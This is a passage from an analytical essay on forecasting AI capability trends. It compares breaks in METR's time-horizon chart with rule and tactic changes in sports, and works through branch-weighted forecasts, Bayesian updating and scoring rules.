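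This is the recent change in AI most like a new rule in a sport, because an outside body imposed it on a known date. As with the shift ban, a forecaster can start with the direct effect. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and if the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, it grows by about 13% in 19 days. That is small compared with METR's usual uncertainty of a factor of two about a single system.

A standing 30-day wait before every release would matter a little more. On any given date, the best public system's horizon would be about 18% shorter than without the wait. The growth rate would stay the same, so the forecaster would only need to move the trend line a month to the right. A forecast of what developers use internally might need no correction, since a delayed release doesn't stop them from training the next model.

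Developers' response is harder to estimate. If they expect a review, they might release weaker versions or sell to approved customers first. Baseball forecasters had the exact wording of the shift ban six months before the first game. AI forecasters don't have equivalent wording, because the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

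A shortage of chips is closer to a change of equipment, since nobody announces its size. A simple model gives its direct effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats AI capability as "effective compute":

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model, and compute multipliers are better algorithms that get more out of each calculation. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If each contributes half of the growth and a chip shortage stopped training compute from growing, progress would run at half its former speed, and a doubling time of 3.5 months would become seven. Developers would respond by working harder on algorithms, but they also need chips to test those, so the slowdown could be even larger.

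Less memory-chip capacity is left to shift to AI than before. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available capacity. If AI already has half, taking memory away from phones and laptops can at most double its supply, and further growth has to come from new factories. Basketball teams faced a similar limit when they replaced long two-point shots with threes, because they had only so many long twos to replace.

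Developers with few chips can still copy developers with many. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Yet Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which mostly come from China, perform as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. A forecaster who looked only at the gap in chips would have expected a longer lag.

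The wording of a proposed ban is public, but its adoption is uncertain. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. In Lucas's example of the tax credit, firms that expect the credit to end buy machines early. Developers who expect a pause likewise have a reason to train and release early. Progress could therefore speed up before a ban, and a forecaster who expected the faster pace to last would be badly wrong once the ban took force.

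### A new tactic that rivals copied within months

Reasoning models resemble the home-run swing or the three-point boom, because one developer found a better method under the same rules and others then adopted it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives their arrival as one possible explanation for the shorter doubling time since 2024.

The big difference is that AI developers copy each other faster than sports teams do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 AI models on one scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, and the ten strongest were within about 0.2 units of each other in late 2025, so the first was ahead of the tenth by four or five months of progress. In the NBA, the average team needed six years to match the share of shots that Houston took from three-point range in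 2014–15.

In baseball, Babe Ruth pulled away from other hitters in 1919, a year or two before home runs were clearly rising across the league, so a careful observer had about a season to notice. In AI, a gap of a few months covers only a handful of releases, so by the time a forecaster has enough results to be sure that a new method works, most rivals may already be using it. Forecasters would do better to treat the first convincing result as evidence about the whole field and to expect the leader's advantage to be short.

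The three-point boom also slowed for a reason that may apply to AI, because teams had fewer and fewer long two-point shots left to replace. Developers likewise had an easy gain while reinforcement learning was a small part of their computing costs, and the forecast that the doubling time will return to seven months is based on this. Neither comparison shows when that would happen, and the NBA's pause ended after four seasons.

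### Training towards the test

Baseball clubs paid hitters for power, and hitters still aim for home runs even though ground balls now help them more than they used to. AI developers also work on what others measure and reward, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that this distorts METR's time horizons.

During 2025 the best systems had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Descriptions of the tasks were public. Many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or exercises in training machine-learning models, which developers were already working on for commercial reasons. A company could buy or generate similar exercises without intending to do well on METR's chart.

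With so few tasks, a weakness in one subject can also lower the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. It solved none of the six tasks that take two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic had avoided training on cybersecurity because of its potential for harm.

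One commenter pointed out that converting success rates into hours strongly magnifies small gains. OpenAI's o3 solved 66% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 solved 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 75%. The nine-point rise from o3 to Opus 4.5 roughly tripled the time horizon.

A METR employee replied that other curves also produce an exponential trend, because success on the suite rises steadily and the suite's task lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The post's author agreed that the trend would probably hold with a different curve, but still thought the choice of topics was the larger risk.

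METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours on the full revised suite and about seven on unpublished tasks alone, which gives a rough idea of the size of this problem. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, the gap equals about 2.6 months of progress, though some of it may come from other differences between the two sets of tasks. The problem affects the level of the trend much more than its slope, unless developers train towards public tasks more heavily each year.

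Sport has an advantage here because a home run produces a run whatever the hitter's motive, while a benchmark score matters only as a sign of ability on other work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that questions from widely used tests have leaked into training data, and recommends tests that outsiders keep secret and renew often. Without such tests, a forecaster has to allow for each benchmark point indicating somewhat less ability over time.

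### When AI speeds up AI research

In November 2026 METR published the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

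METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has exactly doubled, it would be about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

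METR looked at training compute, staffing and the use of AI, much as the scientists measured baseballs instead of counting home runs. This let it rule out one explanation that benchmark scores alone would have left open. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping rival developers, which leaves outsiders in a worse position than Meredith Wills was with the home-run committee. METR had full access and still wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

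Google DeepMind had reached the opposite conclusion about itself a month earlier, around the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model, and Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) covers the company's findings. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

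Both accounts could be right, because the two companies may use AI differently and they measured progress with different indexes. Yet Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, the closest Google had come to the leaders since February, according to Mantell and Stewart. If Google's explanation is correct, a developer can gain on its rivals quickly for reasons other than AI research assistants, so some caution about the 80% is warranted. METR's evidence still deserves more weight in Anthropic's case, because METR looked specifically for other causes there.

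Google's account has also changed. DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that in late November Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors. An executive's interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and he may have been describing the weeks after the October report, when the pace could have changed.

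Cotra estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if progress has doubled. Training compute is growing at about the same rate as before, so all of the extra growth must come from compute multipliers. If the two used to contribute equally, multipliers must now grow three times as fast, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra allows a range of two to three times. Finding multipliers takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If each matters equally, progress on multipliers is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must rise four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises her estimate to about ten times.

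Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range of 4 to 9 would fall to 2.7 to 4.8.

Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt Cotra's figure of a tenfold speed-up. A reader of an analysis by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa considered a case where coding takes half of the working time. If the other half can't be sped up, output can at most double, however fast the coding gets. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to cut the time for nearly everything researchers do, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Either Cotra's figure is too high, or people working with AI are getting a great deal done that AI can't do alone.

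No sport has had a tactic that helped teams invent the next tactic sooner. In basketball, success brings a response that limits it, since defenders guard the arc more closely and the next three is worth less. Faster AI research could produce better AI and then still faster research. Suppose the pace is now twice the old one, and that each additional "old year" of progress (what developers used to achieve in 12 months) makes research 50% faster. How long the next five old years take depends on how much harder each one is than the one before:

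| Each old year is harder than the last by | Time for the next five |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 2.5 years |
| 80% | 3.7 years |

In the top row the pace keeps rising, and any number of further old years takes at most 1.5 years in total. No real process can keep that up forever, so the model would fail at some point. In the bottom row each old year takes longer than the last, although AI is still speeding up the research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's details on bottlenecks and forecasts, so nobody outside the companies can estimate which row is closest.

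### Where the comparison with sport breaks down

Results in sport are zero-sum, so changes that help every team equally don't affect a forecast of wins. But AI capabilities accumulate, and developers build each system on the methods that worked for the last. Forecasting which developer will lead is like forecasting a league table, and the same rating methods apply, though the order may be less stable. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, but two months later Google DeepMind's model was close to the top.

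Many sporting statistics are also bounded. A basketball team can't take more than 100% of its shots from three, and teams do worse long before they reach that share. Benchmark scores are bounded too, and a test stops being useful as scores approach its maximum, but we can't infer the limits of AI from that maximum. The lesson about saturation therefore applies to particular tests and much less to the underlying trend in AI.

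Baseball has a season every year, which gives forecasters a base rate for breaks. Four breaks in about 120 seasons are consistent with a true rate of one every 12 to 110 years (a 95% interval). METR's series starts in 2019, and one apparent break in seven years is consistent with anything from one every 15 months to one every 280 years. The rate of breaks in sports doesn't help narrow that range, because AI developers face different pressures. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks forecasts that have come due and could show which forecasters are reliable.

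AI developers use new systems internally before releasing them, which is something like a sport's trial league, except that the public can't watch. From public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz notes that this argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included. The acceleration surprised METR's staff, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

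Changes in AI are also harder to date than MLB's rule changes, which took effect on opening day. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for early signs of risk from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed that threshold, although Anthropic's August report had concluded otherwise.

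AI lacks a good comparison group, and this is the difference from sports that matters most for estimating causes. METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic sped up more than other developers, but METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Other developers also use AI in their research, so subtracting their progress would remove part of the effect. The same problem arose in baseball when right-handed batters served as the comparison group, because they also faced some shifts. Developers also copy each other's methods and buy many of the same chips.

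A forecaster can take the same steps for AI as for sport, first separating the direct effect of a change from the response to it, then asking who makes the decision, and then looking for measurements of the cause itself. The numbers from sport, such as how long teams take to adapt or how much of an effect remains, are weak evidence about AI.

### Can a long trend absorb the breaks?

One objection to paying so much attention to breaks is that long trends in technology often continue through many of them, as the growth in transistors per chip did. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling every two years for 50 years, as Moore's law predicts, would bring that to 77 billion, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. Manufacturers repeatedly changed materials, machines and designs during that time, but a forecaster who ignored those changes would have overestimated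 the count by about a third.

The arithmetic behind the objection is sound. Suppose growth comes from three equal sources and one suddenly slows by half. Total growth falls by only a sixth, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 8.4. If another source speeds up around the same time, the trend may hardly change. Ho and colleagues found something similar in AI, where individual tests saturate within a few years but scores on the combined scale rise in roughly a straight line.

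However, Moore's law held for the number of transistors but not for everything that had risen with it. The clock speed of desktop processors rose from 33 megahertz in 1990 to about 3 gigahertz in 2002. At that rate it would have reached nearly 300 gigahertz by 2014, but fast desktop chips that year ran at about 4. Heat had become a problem, so designers put several processors on one chip instead. Anyone forecasting the performance of programs that depended on clock speed faced a sharp break, even though the number of transistors kept growing as before.

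Keeping the trend smooth also took more and more work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If steady growth depends on steadily adding researchers, AI that does research changes what kept the trend steady. This single large change affects every capability at once, so the averaging in the three-source example doesn't apply.

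A straight line can also hide changes in pace. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 1.81 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 2.65. Scores rose 0.21 units in the first 15 months and 0.84 in the next 14, about four times as fast. GPT-4 was an unusually large advance, so starting with it exaggerates the contrast. Over the whole period, the average was 0.43 units a year, which looks unremarkable next to the long-run rate of 0.55.

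The growth rate of a total can also rise when the growth rates of its parts do not. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) shows the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Gemini, growing 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three to four times a year and Anthropic about ten times, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. For example, if OpenAI starts out ten times as large as Anthropic and grows 3.5 times a year while Anthropic grows ten times, their combined revenue grows 4.1 times in the first year and 8 times in the fourth. This acceleration ends once Anthropic makes up most of the total, so a forecast that extended the rising growth rate would be too high.

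## Writing an AI forecast that allows for a break

A forecaster who extends a single line through METR's time horizons is assuming that the trend won't break. It has probably broken at least once since 2019, so forecasters should state a probability that it will break again. The procedure below does this using the steps that worked in sport. The starting figure and weights in its worked example are illustrative.

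1. Fix the measure, including the version of the test, the success rate and the date.
2. State the current trend and the regime it comes from.
3. List the breaks that could happen, and whether each would speed progress up or slow it down.
4. Write a forecast conditional on each break, and one for no break.
5. Give each forecast a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
6. Name in advance the observation that would change the weights.

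The first step, defining what to forecast, takes more care for AI than for home runs. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and Naam found that time horizons inside OpenAI and Google were a small fraction of those projected from benchmarks. A usable definition would be "the longest 50% time horizon that METR has published by 1 December 2027, on the task suite it used in November 2026". If METR replaces the suite, the forecaster can convert between the two using systems that METR measured on both.

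For the third step, the trend would slow after a chip shortage, a legal pause or the end of easy gains from reinforcement learning. A new training method, or AI taking over more of the research, would speed it up. In Cotra's fastest case, where the acceleration compounds, superintelligence arrives within a year.

### Three branches from a 50-hour horizon

Suppose the longest horizon today is 50 hours and has doubled every 3.6 months since 2024. The forecaster considers two breaks. In one, the doubling time returns to the seven months of 2019 to early 2025. In the other, it falls to two months, roughly double the pace of 2024–25. After m months with a doubling time of d months, the horizon is 50 × 2^(m/d) hours.

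| Branch | Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old pace | 7 months | 164 hours | 15% |
| No new break | 3.6 months | 504 hours | 60% |
| Faster pace | 2 months | 3,200 hours | 25% |

In working time, these are about one month, three months and a year and a half.

The median is 504 hours, because the cumulative weight passes 50% in the middle branch. The mean is 0.15 × 164 + 0.60 × 504 + 0.25 × 3,200, or about 1,130 hours. No branch has a value close to the mean, and the fast branch contributes 71% of it. If the forecaster moves ten points of weight from the fast branch to the middle one, the median stays the same and the mean falls to about 860 hours.

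The median is the better answer to "what should we expect?", and the mean is useful only when the harm from being unprepared grows in proportion to the horizon. A forecaster who publishes only one should say which, since in this example they differ by a factor of more than two.

Publishing a range is better still. If the result within each branch falls within a factor of two of that branch's stated figure 95% of the time, the middle branch alone gives an 80% range of about 320 to 790 hours. All three branches together give a range of about 190 to 3,500 hours. The wider range is uncomfortably wide, but the narrower one is right only for someone who is sure that no break will come.

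The table also assumes that any break happens on the first day. If the break comes after six months, the slow branch ends at about 290 hours and the fast one at about 1,270, so a forecaster who expects a later break should move the slow and fast figures closer to the middle one.

### How often to expect a break

Past frequency gives a starting point for the weights. If a series has had n breaks in T years, the chance of at least one more in the next t years is

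1 − (T / (T + t))^(n + 1/2)

The formula treats breaks as random events that arrive at a constant but unknown rate. If the rate were known to be λ a year, the chance of no break in t years would be e^(−λt). Because a short record can't determine λ, the formula averages over all rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record. The extra 1/2 comes from the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption, and keeps the estimated chance of a break above zero even when none has happened yet.

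With one break in seven years, the chance of a break in the next two years is 1 − (7/9)^1.5, or 31%. With two breaks it is 1 − (7/9)^2.5, or 47%, and with none it is 12%. Over the 12 months of the worked example, the chance is 18% with one past break and 28% with two.

A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for AI, because it implies that a break is as likely in a year when AI does much of the research as it was in 2020. If AI speeds up research, new methods may arrive more often, and the formula's estimate would then be too low. The estimate also depends on the starting year. A forecaster who counts only from 2024, because the field worked differently before then, finds two breaks in three years and gets a 72% chance of a break in the next two. That figure is too high, since a window chosen to begin at a break will always contain one.

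The formula's result depends mostly on what counts as a break. The move to faster growth in 2024 is the obvious candidate. The further speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic since October 2025 could be a second, but so far it is clear for only one company. If progress has been accelerating smoothly, which Epoch AI's tests could not rule out, there have been no breaks, and a forecaster should fit a curve with a shrinking doubling time instead of using the formula.

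A written rule for when to add a break helps, provided the forecaster chooses it before looking at the result. Epoch AI used such a rule for one of its eight curves, adding a bend only if the better fit outweighed a fixed penalty for the extra parameters (the Bayesian information criterion). But that curve could bend only once, so the rule could not have found a second break.

The formula doesn't give the direction or size of a break, which have to come from knowledge of the causes. The example gives a 40% chance of a break within the year, higher than the 18% or 28% based on past frequency, because METR's work at Anthropic already provides specific evidence of a faster pace. Without that evidence, 40% would be hard to justify.

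### Observations that should change the weights

The branches predict 67, 89 and 141 hours after three months, and 91, 159 and 400 hours after six. The gaps at three months are about the size of METR's usual error, so the forecaster should work out beforehand how much to change the branches' weights after one new measurement.

Suppose METR reports a horizon of 140 hours after three months, almost exactly the fast branch's forecast. If both that figure and the original 50 hours could be off by up to a factor of two, Bayes' rule raises the fast branch from 25% to about 36% and lowers the remaining branch from 15% to about 7%. No new break slips from 60% to about 57% and is still the most likely branch. A reading of 400 hours after six months would be much stronger evidence, raising the fast branch to about 71%.

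Evidence about causes can arrive sooner than evidence about results, as measurements of the baseball's drag would have if anyone had taken them in 2015. Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessing a forecast when specific events occur, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. They also recommend monitoring that can detect sudden changes, and warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

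### The AI Futures Project's revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, had to revise one after a surprise of this kind. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI rapidly taking over AI research. The group now forecasts with a model that simulates AI development many times, each time with different assumptions about quantities such as the growth of computing power.

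The group had already moved towards a faster trend in the spring. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland had cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. This helped bring Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

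In August 2026 the AI Futures Project supplemented its time-horizon method with two others, based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. For the uplift method, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028.

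All three methods gave similar dates, which the group called "a somewhat encouraging sign" that its forecasts were robust. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because the same people had chosen the parameters for all three methods, and the group acknowledged that it might have leaned subconsciously towards its existing views. The methods also shared the rest of the model, so an error there would have affected all three.

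METR's estimate for Anthropic came out less than three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

The group responded mainly by keeping the model and its parameter ranges but discarding every simulated run that didn't match METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of runs reached a speed-up of 1.7. The surviving runs gave a median of February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Also requiring the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 moved the dates later, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than that.

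The group compared this with simpler methods that don't need the full model. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill in choosing which experiments to run) gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Before METR's estimate, Kokotajlo, who expected one soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

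Lifland and colleagues also tried to explain why their model was so far off. They considered wrong parameter values and wrong equations, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. In August, Kokotajlo had assumed that uplift was doubling every five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. That assumption looks slow in hindsight. Anthropic's employee surveys implied a doubling about every 3.6 months, and using that figure would have moved the May 2028 date to about November 2027.

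Filtering the runs is a quick way to re-weight a model, but it doesn't account for the wide range METR gives around its central estimate. It also relies entirely on the model's most extreme runs, which nobody had been able to check against events.

Bayes' rule gives a more cautious answer. Suppose the chance of a true speed-up of 1.7 or more was 4%, and METR would report such a figure 70% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. The report raises the chance from 4% to 23%. If METR would report it mistakenly only 2% of the time, the chance rises to 59%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a forecaster should estimate how often a mistaken report would occur before discarding 96% of a model. The 4% was also uncertain, and a forecaster who had doubted the model in August would have good reason to revise their forecast further.

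Later steps in the forecast depend on assumptions that METR's estimate doesn't test. Using a model derived from the group's, ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, varied how fast AI improves at judging whether a test result will carry over to real use. In this model, AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every task arrives in June 2027 if that skill grows as fast as the rest of AI's research taste, and in February 2029 if it grows a sixth as fast. This assumption would deserve its own branch in the forecast.

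### Reacting too much and too little

In recent AI forecasts, the more common error has been keeping an old fit for too long. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own "continuation of trend" figures, published in March 2025, also underestimated progress because they extended the old trend.

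Forecasts also went wrong by extending a fitted trend years ahead. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt extrapolated a 170-day doubling time and estimated that AI systems were four years away from completing month-long tasks 80% of the time, though with little confidence in a forecast that long. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same growth would take about two and a half years.

Baseball forecasters who didn't adjust for the shift ban lost little accuracy. But someone forecasting AI who assumes a seven-month doubling time for two years, when the true doubling time is 3.6 months, ends up too low by a factor of nine.

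Reacting to noise can do just as much harm. Suppose the doubling time is still 3.6 months, but after three months a measurement happens to come out at 140 hours instead of 89, which is 1.6 times too high. A forecaster who concludes that the horizon now doubles every two months will predict about 3,000 hours at the end of the year, six times the correct figure. Changing the weights, as in the Bayesian calculation, limits this error because the slower branches stay in the forecast.

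In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that many people made the second error after METR's work at Anthropic. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training models, but not for running experiments. If experimental computing power grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computing power for experiments.

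Tadepalli also doubts the figures for how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff. By his calculation, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of staff, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. OpenAI's question compared its best AI with an older model rather than with no AI, so 1.3 is probably too low an estimate of AI's total contribution.

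Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees both errors in the response to METR. Some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, while others were only catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and advises against plans that fail if one arrives that year and plans that fail if one doesn't. A plan that depends only on the median can fail in this way.

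### When more capable language models forecast worse

Forecasters increasingly use language models. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models were more likely to misjudge a break in series that grow faster and faster and may then reverse. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked their capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

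Each model gave five percentiles for a future value, from the 10th to the 90th. Merrill and colleagues calculated the correlation between model capability and forecast accuracy. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

| Series | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, nearest date | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, furthest date | −0.42 |
| Measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
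| Measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated series with linear growth and a crash | +0.61 |
| US house prices from 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Covid-19 cases | −0.54 |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 |

Comparing the two simulated series isolates the cause, because both have a sudden fall but only the epidemics grow exponentially first. More capable models detected the exponential growth better and extended it further, which raised their 90th percentiles but hardly changed their 10th percentiles. When the growth reversed, the high percentiles were far above the outcome.

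Knowing about the possible reversal didn't always help. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s. It noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but followed the trend anyway and forecast a figure about seven million times too high. Telling the models what the numbers represented removed the problem for Covid-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

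Merrill and colleagues chose the house price, Covid-19 and hyperinflation series because they had reversed, so the results can't show how often language models fail this way. The measles data are better evidence, since they cover 1,339 seasons in individual states, whether severe or mild.

The finding may apply only weakly to METR's chart. In the strategy game, the number of technologies could never fall, and more capable models forecast it somewhat better. The longest time horizon so far can't fall either, because it is a record. If the trend breaks, the record can only grow more slowly, so a forecast that extends the trend too far would be wrong by less than one for an epidemic that ends. A forecaster who asks a language model for a range should still check its upper end against a scenario in which growth slows.

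### Scoring the forecast afterwards

Whether the more capable models looked better or worse depended on the scoring rule. The Brier score, a common rule, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. On yes-or-no questions from the strategy game, the more capable models had better Brier scores, with a correlation of +0.45. The correlation was also positive when Merrill and colleagues derived Brier scores from the same percentiles that had done badly.

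Scoring a forecast on a single yes-or-no question misses errors far from the question's threshold. Suppose two forecasters both give a 99% chance that the horizon will exceed 100 hours, and it turns out to be 504 hours. Their Brier scores are identical, even if one put the 90th percentile at 800 hours and the other at 20,000. The continuous ranked probability score captures such differences by adding up the Brier score over every possible threshold. For time horizons, it makes sense to calculate this score on the logarithm of the horizon, so that being wrong by a factor of two is penalized equally at 50 hours and at 500.

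Conditional forecasts need a further rule because only one of the conditions comes true. The forecaster scores the weights on the conditions, then scores the forecast for the condition that occurred, and ignores the other forecasts. With the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, these two scores add up to the score for the joint probability. If a forecaster gave 25% to the condition that occurred and, within it, 30% to the range where the result fell, the joint probability is 7.5%. In base 2, the penalties are 2.00 for the condition and 1.74 for the range, which sum to 3.74, the penalty for 7.5%.

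The condition must be something an outsider can check without looking at the result. "If the doubling time falls to two months, the horizon will be 3,200 hours" can't be scored as a forecast because it is true by arithmetic. A forecast could be scored if its condition were that an outside evaluator finds by June that a second developer's pace has doubled.

Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts conditional on decisions, because a policymaker can learn little from a bare probability about whether a given action would change it. These forecasts are easy to misread because governments are more likely to order a pause after alarming progress. The expected horizon could therefore be longer in years with a pause than in years without one, even if the pause itself slows progress.

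The logarithmic score also gives a price for allowing for a break. Compare the three-branch forecast with one that uses only the middle branch. If the horizon ends the year at 504 hours, the three-branch forecast scores 0.74 points worse, because it gave that outcome only 60% as much probability. If it ends at 3,200, the three-branch forecast scores 18.5 points better. The two forecasts do equally well on average when the chance p of the fast outcome satisfies

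0.74 × (1 − p) = 18.5 × p

which gives p of about 4%. Allowing for the fast branch is worthwhile above that figure, which is well below the 18% chance of a break from past frequency. The threshold would be higher if the middle branch had a wider range of its own.

One year's result can't show whether the weights were good, since an event given a 25% chance should happen a quarter of the time. Forecasters need scores from many series and dates. They should also score a version without the branches on the same questions, a comparison missing from the public rankings of baseball projections. The group behind *AI 2027* has started to track its forecast's accuracy over time. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the group's estimate was 70–90%.

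A forecaster's good record may also not carry over to a new regime. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best-known AI forecasters earned their reputations by taking steady technical trends seriously, while their political and cultural forecasts mostly failed. If laws and geopolitics now decide more of what happens to AI, past success with trend lines is weak evidence of how well a forecaster will judge the probability of a scenario that depends on a pause.
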